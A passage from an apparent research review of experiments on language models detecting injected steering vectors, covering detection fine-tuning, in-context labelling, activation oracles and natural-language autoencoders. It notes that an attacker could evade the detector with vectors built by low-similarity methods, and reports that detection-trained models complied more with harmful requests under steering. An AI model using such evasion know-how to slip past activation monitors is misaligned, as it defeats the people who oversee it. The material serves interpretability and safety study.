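| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% | 33.0% | 42.6% |

Training improves both detection and naming of injected concepts. Qwen 2.5 32B named the right concept in about three quarters of the cases it detected, whereas the untrained Qwen3-235B in Lederman and Mahowald's study managed about a quarter. The injections in the training data probably made the difference, because supervised fine-tuning on ordinary answers didn't produce detection in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*.

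Some of these figures are less reliable than they appear. More than half of the 121 test concepts are the same five words (dog, water, sun, bread and friend) in 13 languages. No model reported an injection in the 125 trials without one, which is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 2.4%, but Gemma's rate was 4 to 6% in a later test of different token positions. Llama 3 8B detected 43% of injections in the main test, but 88% at the same depth in a test of different layers.

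### What the detector responds to

Rivera and Africa explain why this should be learnable with a standard result from statistics. Suppose that the activations a text $x$ could normally produce are spread around an average $\mu(x)$, with a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how much they vary in each direction. The best way to detect a known vector $z$ in the activation $h'$ is then to compute

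$$s = z^\top \Sigma^{-1}\big(h' - \mu(x)\big)$$

and report an injection when $s$ is large. How well this works depends on the signal-to-noise ratio

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \alpha\sqrt{z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z}$$

For example, if ordinary activations have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 4 in another, a push of length 4 is 4 standard deviations in the first direction and 1 in the second. With its threshold set for 1% false positives, the detector finds 95% of the pushes in the first direction and 9% in the second. Detection should therefore rise steeply with strength, as it did in Gemma, which detected none of the injections at a strength of 0.5, 56% at 1, and 94% at 2.

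The formula also implies that the detector needs the direction in advance to detect it. To test this, Rivera and Africa used other methods to make vectors for the same concepts and scaled them to the same length.

| How they made the vector | Cosine similarity to the training kind | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means (the training kind) | 1.00 | 89% |
| Difference in geometric medians | 0.94 | 96% |
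| Difference between cluster centres | 0.91 | 96% |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% |
| Support vector machine | 0.80 | 89% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| Principal component analysis | 0.29 | 1% |
| Independent component analysis | 0.29 | 3% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.24 | 9% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

Detection correlates strongly with similarity to the training vectors (above 0.9). Rivera and Africa warn that an attacker could evade the detector by using a method from the lower half of the table. This would be useful only if those vectors still steer well, and they may not. The researchers matched the vectors' lengths but not their effects on the output, and a vector with a similarity of 0.29 may contain little of the concept.

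Inside Gemma, the changes caused by different concepts converged towards a shared direction. Their average cosine similarity to it rose from about 0.2 at layer 28, the injection layer, to 0.75 at layer 41. A single linear map predicted the change at layer 41 from the injected vector. When the researchers added this predicted change directly, the model was as likely to report an injection as after ordinary steering (a probability of 0.503 against 0.502). Some of this convergence is unavoidable, because all the concepts have to lead to the same opening words, such as "I detect". But the untrained model already had a similar linear map that led to a different direction, so training seems to have redirected an existing computation towards the report.

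### Detection without resistance

All five models that Rivera and Africa tested resisted steering less after being trained to detect it, as the last two columns of the first table show. At high strengths, the untrained models often produced gibberish, which doesn't count as the targeted wrong answer, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. Without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 1% of harmful requests before training and 23% after. With the strongest steering, it complied with 19% before training and 55% after.

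The training also damaged other abilities, most of all in Gemma, whose score on school maths fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Applying the weight changes at 70% strength raised the score to 66.5%, with detection still at 77%. Rivera and Africa suspect that fine-tuning itself erodes refusals and factual recall, and that the model uses the detection signal only for its report, so nothing counteracts the vector. A model would probably need separate training to resist steering.

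*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* trained Llama models to identify which of ten sentences had a vector injected. The smallest model (1 billion parameters) improved its average accuracy across layers and injection strengths from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6%. Training with random vectors instead of concept vectors raised it only to 14.9%. The paper also reports a gain on a task the model wasn't trained on, judging which of two sentences had the stronger injection. Average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, where chance is 50%, although the model reached 100% at the best settings. Training mostly preserved general abilities, so this kind of training doesn't inevitably cause a collapse like Gemma's.

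### Learning from examples in the prompt

Models can also learn to report on injections without any change to their weights. Researchers gave five open models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families a conversation in which they injected a concept during each user message. They prefilled the assistant's earlier replies with the correct labels, and the model had to label the last injection itself.

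With enough examples, all five models did better than chance at identifying whether an injection was at an early, middle or late layer, even for a concept that wasn't in the examples. At its best, Qwen3-32B got every answer right. The models also learned to label injection strengths as low, medium or high. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-32B were nearly perfect at this, and they applied the labels sensibly to strengths that fell between those in the examples.

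The layer result is harder to interpret than the strength result. Each vector came from the layer where the researchers injected it, and they set its strength separately for each layer. A model could therefore identify the layer from the kind of vector or the size of the disturbance, without registering where the vector entered. Qwen3-32B also mostly chose the nearest label for layers that weren't in the examples, but the researchers took the vector and strength limit for these from the nearest of the three original layers, so the same clues were available. For injections in its first seven layers, Qwen leaned towards "late" and "middle", so it can't have relied only on the vector's origin.

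To test whether a model could identify the concept it was steered with, the researchers avoided asking for the concept's name, since steering makes a model say the name anyway. Instead, they told the model to summarise an amendment to the US constitution, but to summarise the next one if it detected a particular concept, such as anger. Gemma-4-31B could do this for anger without being given examples. It also did well with joy, sadness and love, but poorly with fear and disgust. The other models mostly stayed near or below chance, although several managed an easier version in which they had to double the answer to an addition problem.

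An anger vector has no obvious connection to the next amendment, so Gemma must have used the concept as a condition in a longer computation. But it could do the same with an angry message from the user, and no trial put the emotion in the text instead of adding the vector. In the labelling tasks, a model only has to find the earlier message whose activations most resemble the current ones and copy its label, which attention is well suited to do.

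### Models that take activations as input

Another approach is to give the activation to a separate copy of the model as if it were part of the prompt. A copy that has not been trained to read activations does this badly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) put activations from a later layer in place of a token's embedding, and the copy wrote nonsense. They attribute this to the copy never having encountered such an input during training.

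A copy of a model that hasn't been trained to read activations can still extract some information from them. In *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026), Qwen3-4B received an averaged activation from a scientific abstract. Asked for the document's topic, the model replied that the document was empty. When the prompt instead began an abstract for the model to continue, the continuation weakly reflected the topic, though a fifth of the outputs collapsed into repetition.

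LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, trains the copy to answer questions. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it, the researchers run the target model on a prompt that gives it some attribute, such as a persona, and record the activations. Another language model writes questions and answers about that prompt, and the copy learns to give those answers from the activations alone. The released version may be hard to use, since *Doc2LoRA* reports a failed attempt to reproduce it from the published code and weights.

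Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended the training to about a million examples. Besides questions about system prompts, these included yes-or-no questions about texts and the task of predicting the words just before or after the activations. The prompt for the oracle, as they call the trained copy, contains a question mark as a placeholder for each activation $v$. After the second layer, they change the residual stream $h$ at that placeholder to

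$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

This is the steering equation, with the added vector scaled to the length of the activation it joins. The same operation that makes an untrained model ramble about bread becomes, after training, a way to ask what the vector contains. (The scaling discards the vector's length, so the oracle can't judge strength.)

The oracles could recover some information that was nowhere in the text. Researchers had fine-tuned models to give hints about a secret word without saying it, and the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. Oracles also answered questions about invented people whom the models had learned facts about, using only the activations on the person's name. They were right about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

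### What the oracles get wrong

Oracles guess instead of expressing uncertainty, because they weren't trained to express it. They may also answer from the wrong information. Much of their training consists of recovering nearby words, so an oracle can reconstruct the text and answer from that, as anyone with the transcript could.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (*Current activation oracles are hard to use*, 2026) tested for this with maths problems that were either complete or missing a number. They found 54 short passages that were identical in both cases, such as "That means we only need to", and asked the oracle whether information was missing. For 53 of the 54 passages, the oracle gave the same answer in both cases, and it never correctly identified what was missing. In another test, about half of its answers were too vague to be useful.

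Jakkli and colleagues steered a model with a pirate vector so weakly that the text barely changed. A language model that read the text detected nothing odd, but the oracle, which had the activations, detected the shift. This result covers only one concept, but it shows that steering can be detectable in the activations before it is apparent in the text.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that some reported failures came from the scoring. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "no" to everything. On one test of whether a model was flattering the user, an oracle's answers were right 50% of the time, but its scores for "yes" and "no" ranked a flattering case above an honest one 83% of the time. Better training questions and activations from several layers raised their overall benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The improved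 oracles still hallucinate often. Sampling ten answers per item and keeping only the items where at least 80% agreed raised accuracy on the secret-word task from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the items.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their copies without any question-and-answer pairs. One copy describes an activation $h$ in words, and a second copy turns the description back into an activation $\hat h$. Training rewards descriptions that bring $\hat h$ close to $h$, measured by

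$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. The score is 0 if the description is no better than that average and 1 if it is perfect. After an initial round of training on text summaries it was 0.3 to 0.4, and it ended at 0.6 to 0.8. A few paragraphs can evidently hold most of what distinguishes one activation from another at that layer. The descriptions often invent details, such as a quotation that isn't in the text, while getting the general theme right.

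The method can also make steering vectors out of text. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, throughout the description. They then converted both versions to activations and steered the model with the difference between them. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

### Reading an activation and reporting one's own state

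An oracle and a model that reports an injection are trained similarly but do different tasks. The oracle reads an activation recorded in an earlier run and inserted at a reserved position, and its prompt indicates that the activation is there. The activation enters at an early layer, so nearly all the oracle's layers can process it. A model that reports on its own state has no such indication in its prompt. Only the layers after the injection can respond to the vector, which also disturbs the answer they are producing.

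An oracle's correct answer therefore shows that the information is in the activation, but not that the original model could have reported it. None of the oracle training described here included pairs of prompted and steered activations for the same concept, so it didn't train the oracles to tell the two apart.

Two other methods give a model vectors that match no word. A soft prompt, a simpler version of prefix tuning, puts learned vectors at the start of the input, where word embeddings would normally go. In latent reasoning, the model produces part of its reasoning as vectors instead of words. Coconut, a 2024 method, feeds the model's last hidden state back in as the next input, and trains the model by gradually replacing written reasoning steps with these states. *LatentRAG* (2026) does something similar for a system that searches documents, and adds small networks that map the system's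 vectors into the model's input space. It also trains the model to reconstruct the written thought from the vectors, which keeps the reasoning readable.

| Method | What training adjusts | Where the vector goes |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means steering | nothing | onto existing tokens, at a middle layer |
| Soft prompt | the vectors | its own positions, at the input |
| Detection training | the model | onto existing tokens, at a middle layer |
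| Activation oracle | the model | placeholder positions, after the second layer |
| Latent reasoning | the model | its own positions, at the input |

Soft prompts count against a strong version of the training explanation, in which unfamiliarity alone makes a vector unusable. The model was never trained on these vectors, yet it can use them because they were trained to suit its existing weights. Either the vector or the model has to be fitted to the other, and a difference-in-means vector is fitted only as far as the prompts used to compute it happen to allow.

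### The source of a concept or the mark of a vector

The results support a weaker version of the explanation. Training on fewer than 7,000 examples about injections raised detection in Rivera and Africa's models from almost none to as much as 95%, so nothing in the transformer's design prevents a model from reporting a vector. But the signal was there before this training. Some models detect injections without being trained to, others learn to label them from examples in a prompt, and fine-tuning seems to have redirected an existing computation. Ordinary training mainly lacked a reason for models to put the signal into words. Detection training also didn't make the models treat a vector as they would a sentence from a user, which they could weigh and refuse.

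It's doubtful that these models learned anything about the source of a concept. Rivera and Africa trained their models to answer "no" to random vectors, even though a random vector is as much an outside intervention as a bread vector. The correct answer therefore depended on whether a vector resembled the concept vectors, not on whether someone had changed the activations. Detection follows cosine similarity, which suggests that the models learned to detect this resemblance. Singh and colleagues similarly worry that fine-tuning may install a mechanism for the task instead of revealing a general ability. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning produced correct reports that didn't depend on the state they described, and that intervening on the state during training reduced this problem.

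One control suggests that the trained model is more than a detector for concepts. Rivera and Africa told Gemma in the system prompt that the topic was one concept, then injected a different one. The model named the injected concept 70% of the time and never named the one in the prompt, so the text made it miss injections but didn't make it report false ones.

But none of their control conditions puts a concept in the text and leaves the activations alone. This case is hard because, by construction, adding the bread vector at strength 1 to the average activation for the everyday words gives exactly the state that an ordinary request for bread produces at that position. Gemma detected 56% of injections at this strength. To avoid reporting an injection for the ordinary request, it would have to recognize that the text accounts for the bread, which is the role of $\mu(x)$ in the formula. A detector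 that has learned only the direction would report an injection whenever a user asks about bread.
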